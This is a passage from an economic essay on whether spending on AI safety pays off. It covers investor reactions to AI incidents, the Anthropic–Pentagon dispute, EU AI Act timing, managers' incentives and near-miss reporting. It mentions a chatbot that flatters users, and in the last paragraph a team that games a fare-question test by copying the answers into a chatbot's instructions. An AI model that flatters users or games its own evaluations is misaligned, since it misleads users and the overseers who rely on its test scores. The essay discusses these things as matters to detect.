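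Audits may also make systems safer even if few customers read them, because a company that expects its problems to be published has a reason to fix them first. *Whose Risks Count?* cites a study of US mines in which injuries fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. It also cites an independent audit of commercial AI systems, after which the providers narrowed the gaps in error rates it had made public.

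### What customers pay for

Experiments can test whether people would pay for safety if they knew about it. The closest evidence concerns privacy. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) asked people to choose between plans for an AI assistant, with randomly varied features and prices. From their choices, the study estimated how much each feature and each extra dollar reduced a plan's appeal. Dividing the first number by the second gives a price:

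willingness to pay to avoid a feature = effect of the feature on choice / effect of one dollar on choice

On average, people would pay $11.20 a month to prevent staff from reading their conversations, $6.46 to avoid sponsored answers and $2.97 to keep their data out of training. Respondents named price as the main reason for 38% of their choices, which would limit what a provider could charge. An assistant with 100,000 subscribers would earn about $3.6 million a year from promising not to train on their data if all of them paid the average of $2.97 a month, but many would value the promise at less and refuse to pay that much.

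The plans in this experiment stated their features plainly, but real customers have to decide whether to believe the provider. *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026) removed that doubt by offering participants a privacy label that guaranteed no data leak. The average bid for the label was close to the theoretical optimum, though people who used the personalised AI service tended to bid too much. According to the paper, many real labels can't send such a strong signal. The result therefore supports spending on security that a company can prove, but is weaker evidence for spending on security that customers must take on trust.

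Trust seems to have more effect on whether people pay for AI than on how much they pay. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) asked people what they would pay for AI agents that handle everyday tasks. The median was $8.99 a month for help at work, $5 for medicine and physical health, and $2 for mental health. Each extra unit on the study's measure of trust in AI went with 1.52 times the odds of paying anything. If half of one group would pay, about 60% of a group one unit higher in trust would. Among those willing to pay, trust had no significant association with the amount. This suggests that a company is more likely to benefit through more customers than through higher prices. But the study measured trust in AI generally, and people who already like AI may both trust it and want to buy it.

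Honesty about a system's faults can also reduce trust. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested three labels on a chatbot that tended to tell users what they wanted to hear. Among 2,610 participants, a label that only identified the system as AI made no detectable difference compared with no label. Labels that disclosed the flattery or its effects reduced people's stated likelihood of returning by 0.15 and 0.11 standard deviations, respectively. If responses follow a bell curve, the larger effect means that 44% of people who saw the label would be keener to return than the average person who did not, compared with 50% if the label had no effect. The labels had little effect on how much the chatbot's advice swayed people. A company that discloses a fault might therefore lose a few customers without protecting the rest.

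There is less evidence that investing in safety helps with hiring. The claim is most plausible for AI developers, because some AI researchers care about an employer's attitude to safety. But researchers also choose employers for pay, colleagues and access to computing power, and a developer would have to separate these influences before attributing a hire to its safety spending.

### What share prices show

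Investors lose money when a company's reputation suffers, so researchers look for the damage in share prices. In an event study, they estimate the return a company's shares would normally have had, given the movement of the whole market, and subtract it from the actual return. If shares expected to rise 1% fall 2% instead, the abnormal return is −3%. Adding the abnormal returns over several days gives the cumulative effect of the news.

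Song, Deng and Wang (2024) examined 120 failures of AI services at listed companies in *Are companies better off with AI?* and found that they reduced firm value. The losses were larger for smaller companies and for more recent failures. Investors reacted most strongly to failures of accuracy, followed by safety, privacy and fairness. This order favours spending on reliability, which customers notice, over spending on fairness, whose benefits may go to people who aren't customers.

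Durongkadej, Hu and Wang (2024) found a much larger loss in *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?*, with an average abnormal return of −21.04% after AI incidents, but they studied only five US firms. In a sample of five, one company whose shares fell by 80% could account for 16 of the 21 points. The wider financial industry lost only 0.13% over three days. The 21% figure is a poor basis for a finance director's estimate of what an ordinary chatbot error would cost.

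Research on cyber incidents, which has many more cases, gives further reason for caution. In *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues found an average abnormal return of −0.89% for incidents between 2012 and 2022. This result looked highly significant with conventional methods, but those methods overstate the strength of the evidence because incidents make share prices more volatile and the shares of similar companies tend to move together. After correcting for both problems, they could no longer distinguish the overall effect from zero. Data breaches still stood out, with an average loss of 1.3%, as did incidents at health companies, with a loss of 5.2%. A company that holds medical records therefore has a stronger reputational case for security than one whose chatbot only answers questions about opening hours.

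Even a reliably measured fall in the share price overstates lost trust, because it includes the fines, compensation and repairs that investors expect. If a company worth $1 billion loses 2% of its value, or $20 million, and investors expect $12 million of direct costs, at most $8 million of the loss reflects damage to its reputation. A budget request that attributes the whole $20 million to reputation and then adds the fines counts them twice and overstates the benefit.

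These studies cover companies that have already had an incident. In *The Social Risks of Generative AI*, Ceccarelli and Wang (2026) asked whether investors reward good risk management before an incident. They compared companies by their existing ESG scores (ratings of environmental, social and governance performance) after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which drew attention to both the promise and the dangers of AI. They excluded technology firms and adjusted for how much each company stood to gain from AI. Over about two weeks, low-scoring companies did 4 percentage points worse than high-scoring ones.

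The effect was concentrated in the bottom fifth of companies, which did 2.3 points worse than those in the middle. Differences further up the scale were small and statistically insignificant. The effect was also stronger among companies with more exposure to AI, and the scores for privacy and data security mattered most. If ESG scores are a fair guide, investors penalise conspicuous carelessness more clearly than they reward excellence. A company with no programme could then gain something from a basic one, but the case for expanding a good programme would be weaker.

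Ceccarelli and Wang think that companies with low ESG ratings now pay more for capital. After ChatGPT's release, the price of insurance against a large fall in these companies' shares rose, while analysts' profit forecasts changed no differently for them than for high-rated companies. In 2023 and 2024, among companies with high AI exposure, a portfolio that bought low-rated shares and bet against high-rated ones gained about 55%. Ceccarelli and Wang interpret this gain as investors' reward for bearing the risk, but it could also mean that investors overreacted in 2022 and the low-rated companies then recovered. ESG scores also cover far more than AI, so a company can't assume that hiring three people to read chatbot conversations would lower its cost of capital.

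*Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) ran a broader test, using 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles to track several kinds of AI risk in the news between 2016 and 2025. It checked whether shares more sensitive to each kind earned different returns. Only misinformation risk showed a consistent effect on returns.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

According to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, attributes the company's success to its aim of building safe AI. He argues that businesses want models they can easily control and understand. This is plausible, and it fits the evidence that investors punish inaccurate systems most. But businesses also buy Anthropic's models because they are capable, so we can't tell from sales alone how much of the company's success comes from safety.

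The Pentagon was a customer that wanted control too. It had a $200 million contract with Anthropic, the first frontier developer to put models on classified government networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). After Anthropic refused to lift its restrictions on surveillance and weapons, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally designated it a supply-chain risk in March 2026. The department then ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in defence work.

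Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the government had relied on two statutes. In April, the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the ban while it considered the case, calling the potential harm "primarily financial in nature" (MeriTalk, *Federal Court Denies Anthropic’s Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting*). Contractors could still use Claude outside their Pentagon work. In August, a district court in California ruled for Anthropic under the other statute, which requires sabotage or subversion by an adversary. It found that enforcing contractual limits in good faith did not qualify.

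The appeals court reached the opposite result under a separate statute on 25 September, by two votes to one. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* explains that the majority focused on Anthropic's ability to enforce its terms by training restrictions into the model. The judges thought this gave the department reasonable grounds to fear that a critical defence system might "fail to engage". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress meant the law for threats such as foreign sabotage, not for an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November, with the Pentagon's ban still in force.

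Amodei's claim and the Pentagon's complaint are compatible because "safe" can refer to a model's reliability or to its refusal of some requests. A bank is paying for a model that follows its instructions and doesn't invent refund policies, so it benefits from safety work that makes the model more reliable. The Pentagon objected to a model that might refuse its instructions. Most business customers will never ask for autonomous weapons, so this refusal doesn't affect them, but any customer may worry about which of its own requests a supplier will block next.

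The dispute gave other customers better evidence that Anthropic means what it promises, because a company that only pretended to care about its restrictions would probably have dropped them to keep the contract. It is uncertain whether those customers will pay for that assurance. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the company's prospectus warns of "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, and says that customers may delay or forgo purchases or demand extra contractual protection. Prospectuses are supposed to list risks, so this is not a forecast, but the prospectus also describes the returns on safety as unclear. To replace the $200 million contract through reputation alone, Anthropic would need other customers to spend $200 million more because it refused the Pentagon's terms.

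## The value of keeping options open

An AI risk programme may let a company take steps later that would otherwise be impossible, or slower and more expensive. A bank that already tests its AI systems could enter a country with strict AI rules sooner than a rival that first has to recruit testers. Economists call this a real option, meaning a small investment that lets a company act later without obliging it to. Bevilacqua and colleagues trace the idea to financial options, in which an investor pays a small sum for the right to invest later.

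An insurer pays when a specified loss occurs, without any decision by the policyholder, whereas a real option produces a return only if managers learn something and then act on it. They can also let the option lapse. To value an option, a company has to know what it might do, what new information would prompt it to act, what acting would cost and when the opportunity would expire, so hoping that responsible AI will prove useful one day is not enough.

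### What a programme makes possible

The cheapest option may be a list of the AI systems a company uses. The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include many tools for screening job applicants. Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) explains that under the European Commission's draft guidance, a tool's classification depends on how much it influences decisions in practice, so a tool may still be high-risk even if a manager formally has the final say. Purchase records don't show this influence, so someone has to ask the recruiters how they use the tool. A company that has already asked can start complying with a new rule at once.

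A testing team is most valuable when a new rule takes effect quickly. In July 2026 the EU banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, with effect from 2 December. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the ban also covers systems built for other purposes if they foreseeably produce such images and lack reasonable safeguards. Suppliers of image generators had little more than four months between the final text and the ban taking effect. A supplier that already had testers and filters could spend that time finding gaps, while one without them had to put both in place or risk having to leave the European market.

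Monitoring tools produce records that a company can't create later. If a company starts logging its chatbot's answers in 2027, it can't show a customer or regulator how the chatbot performed in 2026.

Written procedures can also ease entry to a regulated market. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reports that providers of high-risk systems who follow a new European standard, EN 18286, are presumed to meet the AI Act's quality management requirements. They must still show that they meet the Act's other requirements.

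### The capability term in the ROI framework

Bevilacqua and colleagues include such benefits in their formula as "returns as capabilities". In their example, the $1 million risk platform already has an ROI of 485% from an avoided fine and good publicity. The managers then realise that another $0.3 million would let them use the platform for software testing too, which would save $0.5 million in the second year, or $0.45 million after discounting. The company gains $0.15 million, yet its overall ROI falls to 385% because the return on the extra investment is only 50%.

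The example is a poor illustration of an option, because the managers know from the start that they will make the saving. A realistic calculation would include the chance that the company never uses the capability.

As with reputation, a separate term makes it easy to count a benefit twice. The framework lists avoided fines and lower compliance costs as economic returns, and skill in regulatory compliance as a capability. If a company expects to avoid $2 million in fines and adds another $2 million for its ability to comply with the same rule, it has counted one saving twice. The capability adds value only if it brings a further benefit, such as sales in a new market or cheaper compliance with a later rule. Bevilacqua and colleagues acknowledge that their framework is "not backed by data", so it can't show how large these returns usually are.

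### Start now or wait a year

Consider a company that sells software for screening job applicants. It thinks there is a 30% chance that a strict rule will arrive in two years. If the rule comes, being ready will protect $5.5 million of value, net of later compliance costs. Preparation costs $1 million now and is worthless if the rule never comes. At a 10% discount rate, the net present value of starting now, in millions of dollars, is

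0.3 × 5.5 / 1.1² − 1 = 0.36

The company would gain $0.36 million on average, so the usual test favours going ahead. But perhaps it could wait a year, by which time it would know whether the rule was coming. Preparing in a hurry would cost $1.4 million, which the company would spend only if it needed to. If a late start still gave full protection, waiting would be worth

0.3 × (5.5 / 1.1² − 1.4 / 1.1) = 0.98

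Waiting is therefore worth $0.62 million more than starting now. Late preparation costs 40% more, but in seven cases out of ten the company spends nothing if it waits.

A late start may not protect everything, though. Customers might sign with a competitor that is ready, or the company might miss the deadline.

| Share of the $5.5 million that a late start protects | Value of waiting | Better choice |
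|---|---|---|
| 100% | $0.98 million | Wait |
| 80% | $0.71 million | Wait |
| 55% | $0.37 million | Almost equal |
| 40% | $0.16 million | Start now |
| 25% | $0 (a late start would not be worth its cost) | Start now |

Starting now is the better choice only if a late start would secure less than about 55% of the protection. A manager who wants the money this year therefore has to show what the company would lose by starting next year, which is harder than showing that the programme has a positive net present value.

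In 1982, McDonald and Siegel showed in *The Value of Waiting to Invest* that the rule "invest if benefits exceed costs" leaves out the value of waiting when a company can't undo an investment. They found that, under reasonable assumptions, it could be best to wait until the benefits were twice the cost. In the example, the expected benefits of starting now are only 1.36 times the cost.

### When uncertainty favours delay

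Uncertainty about future rules, which advocates of early spending often cite, is by itself a reason to wait. With a 10% chance of protecting $16.5 million, starting now would be worth $0.36 million, while waiting would be worth $1.24 million. If the rule were certain to come but preparation protected only $1.65 million, the expected benefit would be the same, and starting now would still be worth $0.36 million. Waiting, however, would be worth only $0.09 million, because the company would pay the higher price and learn nothing.

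Companies may well delay investment until uncertainty is resolved. In *Wait-and-see*, Stokey (2016) modeled tax changes and found that uncertainty about a single policy change leads a firm to stop investing for a time, then take up the shelved projects once the policy is settled.

*Time-to-build and the inverse U-shape investment-uncertainty relationship* models investment in projects that take time to complete. When the delay is short, more uncertainty discourages investment, but when it is long enough, some increase in uncertainty can encourage it. If preparation takes two years and the company will have only one year's notice of a rule, it can't wait for the rule to be announced and still be ready when it takes effect. These are models of ordinary commercial investment, so they support the logic of the argument but don't show how long AI preparation takes.

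Irreversible losses can favour either starting now or waiting. Money spent preparing for a rule that never arrives is lost, which favours waiting, but the company might be able to use the same testers and software elsewhere. If they would be worth $500,000 to it after a year without the rule, the value of starting now rises from $0.36 million to $0.68 million. Starting now is then the better choice unless a late start would secure at least 78% of the protection. Waiting can also cause losses that can't be reversed, such as missing records or an accident during the year. A developer's research on controlling future models may take years, so waiting for proof of danger could leave it too little time to respond.

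The company could also spend a smaller amount now and delay the rest of the $1 million. Suppose a late start would secure only 40% of the protection, but spending $100,000 now on an inventory and better records would raise that to 90%. After subtracting the $100,000, this plan is worth about $0.75 million, compared with $0.36 million for starting in full now and $0.16 million for waiting without preparing. *Time to Build, Option Value, and Investment Decisions* similarly criticises standard discounting for treating a project's spending pattern as fixed when managers can adjust it as information arrives.

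### The postponement of the EU AI Act

Companies preparing for the AI Act faced this choice in 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed several obligations but left others in place.

| Obligation | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
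| Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content, for systems on the market before August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI system | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

The rules for recruitment and credit scoring were delayed by 16 months. Those for regulated products were delayed by only 12, because their original deadline under *Article 113, EU AI Act* was already August 2027. The most relevant date for a company with a customer-service chatbot didn't change. Clancy (2026), in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*, notes that banks still had to tell customers about their use of chatbots from August.

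The delay happened largely because the technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records that the first standard, EN 18286, took effect on 14 October 2026. The high-risk rules had been due to apply ten weeks earlier.

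There seems to be no data on what individual companies gained or lost, but some effects can be inferred from the law. Companies that prepared early spent money sooner than necessary. At a 10% discount rate, spending $1 million 16 months too early costs about $120,000. If the rule in the worked example arrived 16 months later than expected, the value of starting now would fall from $0.36 million to $0.20 million. These companies also had to prepare without the standards, so they may have to redo some of their work.

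Some of their work may now be unnecessary. The regulation narrowed the definition of a "safety component", so AI that only improves convenience or efficiency no longer counts as one unless its failure would endanger people or property. It also moved most requirements for AI in machinery out of the AI Act. Machine makers can probably still use much of their preparation, because the Commission must write similar requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028.

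Companies that prepared late kept their money for longer and can now work from the first standard, but they took a risk. TechTarget's *EU AI Act compliance deadline is here* (2026) reports that the postponement entered into force only six days before the old deadline. In the spring, tportal's *Europski parlament odgađa ključne dijelove AI Acta* reported a consultant's warning that companies that had waited would be the most exposed if negotiations ran past August, since the original dates would then apply. The company in the worked example learns about the rule a year in advance, whereas these companies could see a delay coming for months but had no legal certainty until the last week.

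The Act also gives companies a reason to launch products before the new dates. A high-risk system already on the market by then is exempt from the rules until its design changes significantly, unless it is meant for public authorities. *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026) quotes Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, as saying that a hiring system launched before December 2027 "may remain outside the AI Act indefinitely". A supplier could gain more from this exemption than from early compliance, but would have to avoid major redesigns to keep it. That would seriously restrict an AI product and give up some of the flexibility that a real option is supposed to provide.

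The overall saving is unclear. The European Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) estimated that its proposals could save businesses up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029, but that figure covers a much wider package of digital rules.

Most advisers told companies to keep preparing, though many of them sell compliance services. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives a better reason than most, which is that the new dates are fixed regardless of when the standards appear. But the original dates were fixed too, and most of the standards were still unfinished in October, so a company could reasonably allow for some chance of another delay. It could also allow for new rules arriving quickly, as the ban on intimate images did within months.

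### Tools that go out of date

Early spending can also lose value because AI changes quickly. A filter tuned to one model's mistakes may be of little use with the next one. If $600,000 of the $1 million in the example paid for tools that the company had to replace when the rule arrived, the value of starting now would fall from $0.36 million to $0.21 million. Waiting would look better still, because late starters would buy tools designed for the newer models.

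The usual reply is that skills and records last longer. Bevilacqua and colleagues list knowledge and skills separately from platforms and infrastructure, but they don't estimate how long either group lasts. The first AI Act standard gives this reply some support. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a standard for AI providers' quality management systems, so a company can keep many of the same procedures when it replaces a model.

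Some skills and records don't last, however. Testers leave, knowledge of how to trick last year's model becomes outdated, and an inventory is soon wrong if nobody updates it. An airline's list of 2,000 questions about fares, with correct answers, can be used to test any chatbot until the fare rules change. Software that detects how one model phrases things when it is making them up may have to be replaced at the next upgrade. If the airline can fund only one of the two before it knows which regulations are coming, the list is the safer purchase.

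## Managers' time horizons and the invisibility of prevented harm

An airline's list of fare questions may stay useful for a decade, but the manager who pays for it will probably change jobs sooner. That manager may bear the cost in this year's results while a successor collects the benefit, so managers may refuse a programme that would be good for the company. A net present value calculation leaves out this conflict because it treats the company as a single decision-maker that bears the costs and collects the benefits.

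### A benefit in year six for a manager who leaves in year three

Suppose a programme costs $1 million now and will save the company $3 million in year 6. At a discount rate of 10%, the saving is worth $1.69 million today, so the company gains $690,000. The head of a division, whose yearly bonus is 1% of the division's profit, decides whether to approve the programme. Approving it costs her $10,000 of this year's bonus. The saving will add $30,000 to the bonus in year 6, but if she leaves after three years, her successor will get it.

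Most managers don't know exactly when they will leave. If she has a one-in-three chance of leaving each year, she will stay for three years on average, and the chance that she is still there after six is (2/3)^6, or about 9%. The extra bonus in year 6 is then worth this much to her today:

0.088 × $30,000 / 1.1^6 = about $1,500

She still loses about $8,500 by approving the programme. The chance that she will leave has the same effect as raising her discount rate from 10% to 65%, and it matters more the longer she has to wait.

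| When the saving arrives | Saving needed to justify $1 million for the company | Saving needed to justify it for the manager |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | $1.10 million | $1.65 million |
| Year 3 | $1.33 million | $4.49 million |
| Year 6 | $1.77 million | $20.2 million |

Giving the manager shares in the company probably won't solve this problem, because investors can rarely see what a programme will prevent. If they could, the share price would rise as soon as she approved the programme, and she could sell at the higher price when she left.

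A manager also bears only a small part of a disaster's cost. Suppose a company has a 2% chance each year of losing $80 million, and a programme costing $600,000 a year would halve that chance. The company gains $200,000 a year on average. A manager with a $100,000 bonus, again 1% of profit, gives up $6,000 of it to fund the programme. In a disaster she can lose no more than the bonus and her job, which might be worth another $300,000 to her. Reducing the chance of that by one percentage point is worth $4,000 to her, so she would refuse to fund the programme even if she planned to stay for decades. Without it, she has a 94% chance of avoiding a disaster for the next three years.

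These examples assume the manager cares only about money. Many managers also care about their customers and their company, so only evidence can show how far they behave this way.

### What finance executives say they would cut

*The economic implications of corporate financial reporting* (Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, 2005) surveyed 401 finance executives and interviewed another 20. When asked what a company might do if it seemed likely to miss its earnings target near the end of a quarter, 80% of those who answered said they would cut discretionary spending such as research, advertising and maintenance, and 55% would delay a new project even if this sacrificed a little value. Only 8% would alter accounting assumptions. One interviewee explained that auditors can second-guess a company's accounting but can't readily challenge its ordinary business decisions. Spending on AI testing is an easy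 target for such cuts because it lowers this quarter's profit and customers won't notice at once if it stops.

The survey also described a project that would return 16% a year at a company whose capital costs 12%. Analysts expected earnings of $1.90 a share, and taking it on would reduce that quarter's earnings by 10 cents a share.

| Earnings without the project | Earnings with it | Average probability of going ahead | Executives certain to go ahead |
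|---|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $1.90 | 80% | 45% |
| $1.90 | $1.80 | 59% | 18% |
| $1.80 | $1.70 | 55% | 17% |
| $1.40 | $1.30 | 52% | 19% |

The project is equally profitable in every row. When it would make the company miss the forecast, the average probability of accepting it fell by 21 percentage points, and the probability at technology companies was 51%. The last row surprised Graham and colleagues, who had expected more executives to accept the project once the company was going to miss its target anyway.

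Career concerns seem to explain more of the desire to meet targets than bonuses do. More than three-quarters of the executives agreed that managers' concern for their outside reputation helps explain it, while 40% said the same of employees' bonuses. "I miss the target, I'm out of a job," one said. Executives may find it easier to admit worrying about their reputation than about their pay, but if the answers are honest, changing the bonus formula will only partly solve the problem.

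Most of the executives thought they were acting in the company's interest, because investors often treat a narrowly missed target as a sign of hidden trouble and sell. Given that reaction, a manager who cuts the testing budget to meet the target may be making the best choice available. The survey is limited, since only about one in ten of the people approached took part, and they described what they might do in a hypothetical case.

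### Injuries at companies close to their forecasts

Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, studied worker injuries at companies under pressure to meet earnings expectations. They matched US government injury records to companies' earnings and analysts' forecasts. MEC&F Expert Engineers' *Workplace Injuries Are More Common When Companies Face Earnings Pressure* (2017) reports that the sample contained 35,350 yearly records of individual workplaces from 868 companies outside finance and regulated industries.

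Injury rates were higher at companies that met or just beat the forecast than at those that missed it or beat it comfortably. According to OHS Insider, about one worker in 24 was injured at the first group of companies, compared with one in 27 at the others. At a company with 10,000 workers, this would mean about 46 more injured people.

The extra injuries were associated with heavier workloads and unusual cuts in discretionary spending. Caskey and Ozel measured only the total of this spending, so their conclusion that the cuts reached training and supervision is an inference. Companies that barely meet a forecast may also differ from others in ways the study didn't account for.

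In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017), Caskey and Ozel report that the link was weaker in highly unionised industries, in states where injuries cost employers more in workers' compensation, and at companies with many government contracts, which a poor safety record can put at risk. This is the most useful finding for a company designing a remedy, because in each case someone makes the cost of an injury harder for managers to ignore.

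Attention from investors can even help. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* found lower injury rates at companies followed by more analysts, especially where internal governance was weak. Managers at these companies were also more likely to discuss safety on earnings calls. The harm may therefore come from pressure to hit a particular number rather than outside scrutiny in general. But analysts can ask about injuries because employers have to record them. When a passenger gets a wrong answer from a chatbot and gives up, analysts have no record to ask about.

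### Why cuts look harmless at first

A manager who cuts prevention may sincerely believe it was wasteful, because for a while the results seem to confirm it. *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) explains why, based on more than a dozen case studies in industries including cars, chemicals and semiconductors. It treats a process's capability, such as the reliability of a machine, as a stock that maintenance builds up and wear runs down. When staff skip maintenance, they have more time for production, so output rises at once. The machine still works well because of past maintenance, and the breakdowns come later.

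The same could happen at a retailer whose AI agent approves refunds. Suppose the retailer pays reviewers $400,000 a year to find and correct the agent's mistakes, and a manager lays off the reviewers. Mistakes are rare at first, but they accumulate as products and policies change.

| Year after the cut | Wages saved | Extra wrong refunds | Net effect that year | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
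| 1 | $400,000 | $50,000 | +$350,000 | +$350,000 |
| 2 | $400,000 | $200,000 | +$200,000 | +$550,000 |
| 3 | $400,000 | $450,000 | −$50,000 | +$500,000 |
| 4 | $400,000 | $800,000 | −$400,000 | +$100,000 |
| 5 | $400,000 | $1,250,000 | −$850,000 | −$750,000 |

If the manager leaves after three years, she can claim to have saved $500,000. Rehiring the reviewers will make her successor's results worse at first, because their wages start immediately and the accumulated faults take time to correct.

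Managers can also draw the wrong lesson from their own success. In one of Repenning and Sterman's examples, a manager who needs six more hours of productive work per person each week puts pressure on her team. Staff find two hours by taking fewer breaks and four by skipping training and improvement work. The manager sees only the six extra hours, concludes that the team had been slacking, and overestimates the effect of the pressure threefold. When performance later declines, she applies more pressure.

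Promotions reinforce the habit. A project leader at one of the companies in the article said that he had risen by rescuing projects in trouble. Over time, such people fill the senior posts and promote others like themselves. In an AI company, the engineer who works all night to stop a faulty model from leaking customer data will be better known than the one whose test prevented a similar leak months earlier.

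Repenning and Sterman also describe companies that escaped. In 1991 the chemicals company Du Pont found that, relative to the value of its plants, it spent 10–30% more on maintenance than the industry's leaders, yet its plants were out of action more often. Its mechanics were spending their time on breakdowns. At plants that adopted a programme of planned maintenance, direct maintenance costs fell by an average of 20%, while they rose by 7% at 23 comparable plants. At a BP refinery in Ohio, costs rose by 30% in the first six months of a similar programme. One team there later saved $1.5 million a year with a $5,000 repair it had known how to make for eight years.

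These are hand-picked success stories, and plants that joined early may have had better managers. The refinery also had more than 640 pump failures in 1991, so its staff could soon see whether maintenance was working. A company trying to prevent a disaster that has a 1% chance of happening each year may never find out whether its efforts worked.

### When a company can measure only half the job

One response would be to pay managers for good results. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) showed how this can go wrong when a job includes several tasks and the employer can't measure all of them well. An employee with two tasks might earn

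wage = β + α₁x₁ + α₂x₂

where β is a fixed salary, x₁ is her measured performance in launching features, x₂ is her measured performance in safety, and α₁ and α₂ are the payments for each unit. Suppose an hour's work adds one unit to either measure and she finds both tasks equally tiring. If α₁ is higher than α₂, she will spend all her time on features. To get some of both, the company has to pay the same rate for each.

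But measurements contain errors, and tying pay to them makes her income depend partly on luck. If the errors in the two measures are unrelated, the cost of that risk for each task is

½ × r × α² × σ²

where r is her aversion to risk and σ² is the variance of the measurement error. Doubling the payment rate quadruples this cost. For prevented AI accidents, σ² is so large that any substantial α₂ costs too much. The company then has to keep α₁ low as well, so that safety doesn't lose out, and its best choice may be a fixed salary with no bonus. This works only if she will do a reasonable amount of work without one.

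Suppose a product manager on a fixed salary works 40 hours a week and, as the company asks, spends 30 on features and 10 on testing. If an hour on features is worth $200 to the company and an hour on testing is worth $500, her week is worth $11,000. The company then introduces a bonus for features, and she works 45 hours, all on features. Her measured output rises by 50%, but her week is now worth only $9,000, before subtracting the bonus. Few real employees would abandon testing completely, but the bonus gives all of them a reason to do less of it.

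Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest two alternatives to rewarding the unmeasured task. A company can assign hard-to-measure and easy-to-measure tasks to different people, or it can set rules that restrict what employees do. Independent testing teams are an example of the first approach, and release gates are an example of the second.

### What responsible-AI staff report

Interviews with people who do this work suggest that many technology companies have the incentive problem described in the model. In *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020) interviewed 26 practitioners from 19 organisations, mostly in late 2019. Eleven did their responsible-AI work as volunteers, outside their official jobs, and volunteers had trouble fitting it into their performance reviews. Most interviewees said they lacked measures of the work's true impact, and some had to describe it with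 standard product figures such as clicks or new users.

In the interviews, prevention also sometimes depended on someone finding a problem first. Several companies created a full-time team only after volunteers, sometimes at risk to their careers, had investigated possible bias in models that were about to go into use. Companies most often acted because of catastrophic media attention, and some staff tried to create the same pressure in advance by asking in meetings what would happen if the investigative news site ProPublica found out.

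*I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) notes that many practitioners now have responsible AI as a formal part of their jobs, though leaders still often resist them. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of practitioners and found that more than 120 mentioned companies giving this work lower priority than other AI development. Many reported that leaders resisted the work when it would cost money or delay a launch. Start-ups had more difficulty than large companies because they were often struggling to survive.

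The interview studies averaged 27 participants, often people who do responsible-AI work and may think it deserves more money, so the figure of 120 doesn't mean that three-quarters of companies neglect safety. A leader who refuses to delay a launch may also be right. But the AI Index survey, which asked a different group, also found that budgets were a common obstacle.

Deng and colleagues also describe the arguments staff use to get funding. Many appeal to long-term profit and reputation, but some teams became more willing to invest once customers asked for a feature such as explanations of a model's decisions. Deng and colleagues distinguish this from the long-term argument because the financial benefit is immediate. A manager with a three-year horizon would make the same distinction, so a request for funds may do better if it begins with a contract the company could lose this year.

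### Making prevention visible sooner

Near-miss reports record faults that could have caused harm but didn't, such as when a refund agent tries to pay a customer twice and a reviewer stops it. They give a manager something to show for prevention within months. But the number of reports depends on both how many faults occur and how willing staff are to report them. If a manager's bonus depends on having few near misses, she has a reason to discourage reports, and if it depends on having many, her staff will report trivial ones.

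Fear can have the same effect even when no bonus is at stake. In all the organisations that Repenning and Sterman studied, engineers routinely concealed serious design problems because they feared punishment. At one company, they called the weekly progress meeting the "liars' club" because each hoped someone else's defects would come to light first.

A company can check its error reports against a random sample. Suppose independent reviewers read 1,000 of the refund agent's conversations and find 30 serious errors, of which the product team had reported 6. A year later, they read another 1,000 and find 20, of which the team had reported 12. Reports have doubled although errors have fallen by a third, so a company that looked only at the reports would wrongly conclude that errors had increased.

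Managers can also use test results to get credit sooner. If a division head funds a programme this year and the agent soon makes fewer serious errors in tests, she can show an improvement before she leaves, even if the main financial benefit comes in year 6.

Tests are also easy to game. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in South Carolina who was caught in 1989 giving students the answers to a state test to improve her own performance rating. A chatbot team that knows the airline's 2,000 fare questions could similarly copy the correct answers into the chatbot's instructions. The chatbot would then score perfectly on those questions without getting better at others. People outside the team can write a second set and keep it secret. If the chatbot gets 98% on the known questions and 85% on the secret ones, the company should believe the 85%. These outsiders will need to replace the secret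 questions regularly, because the team will learn what they cover from the failures it has to fix.

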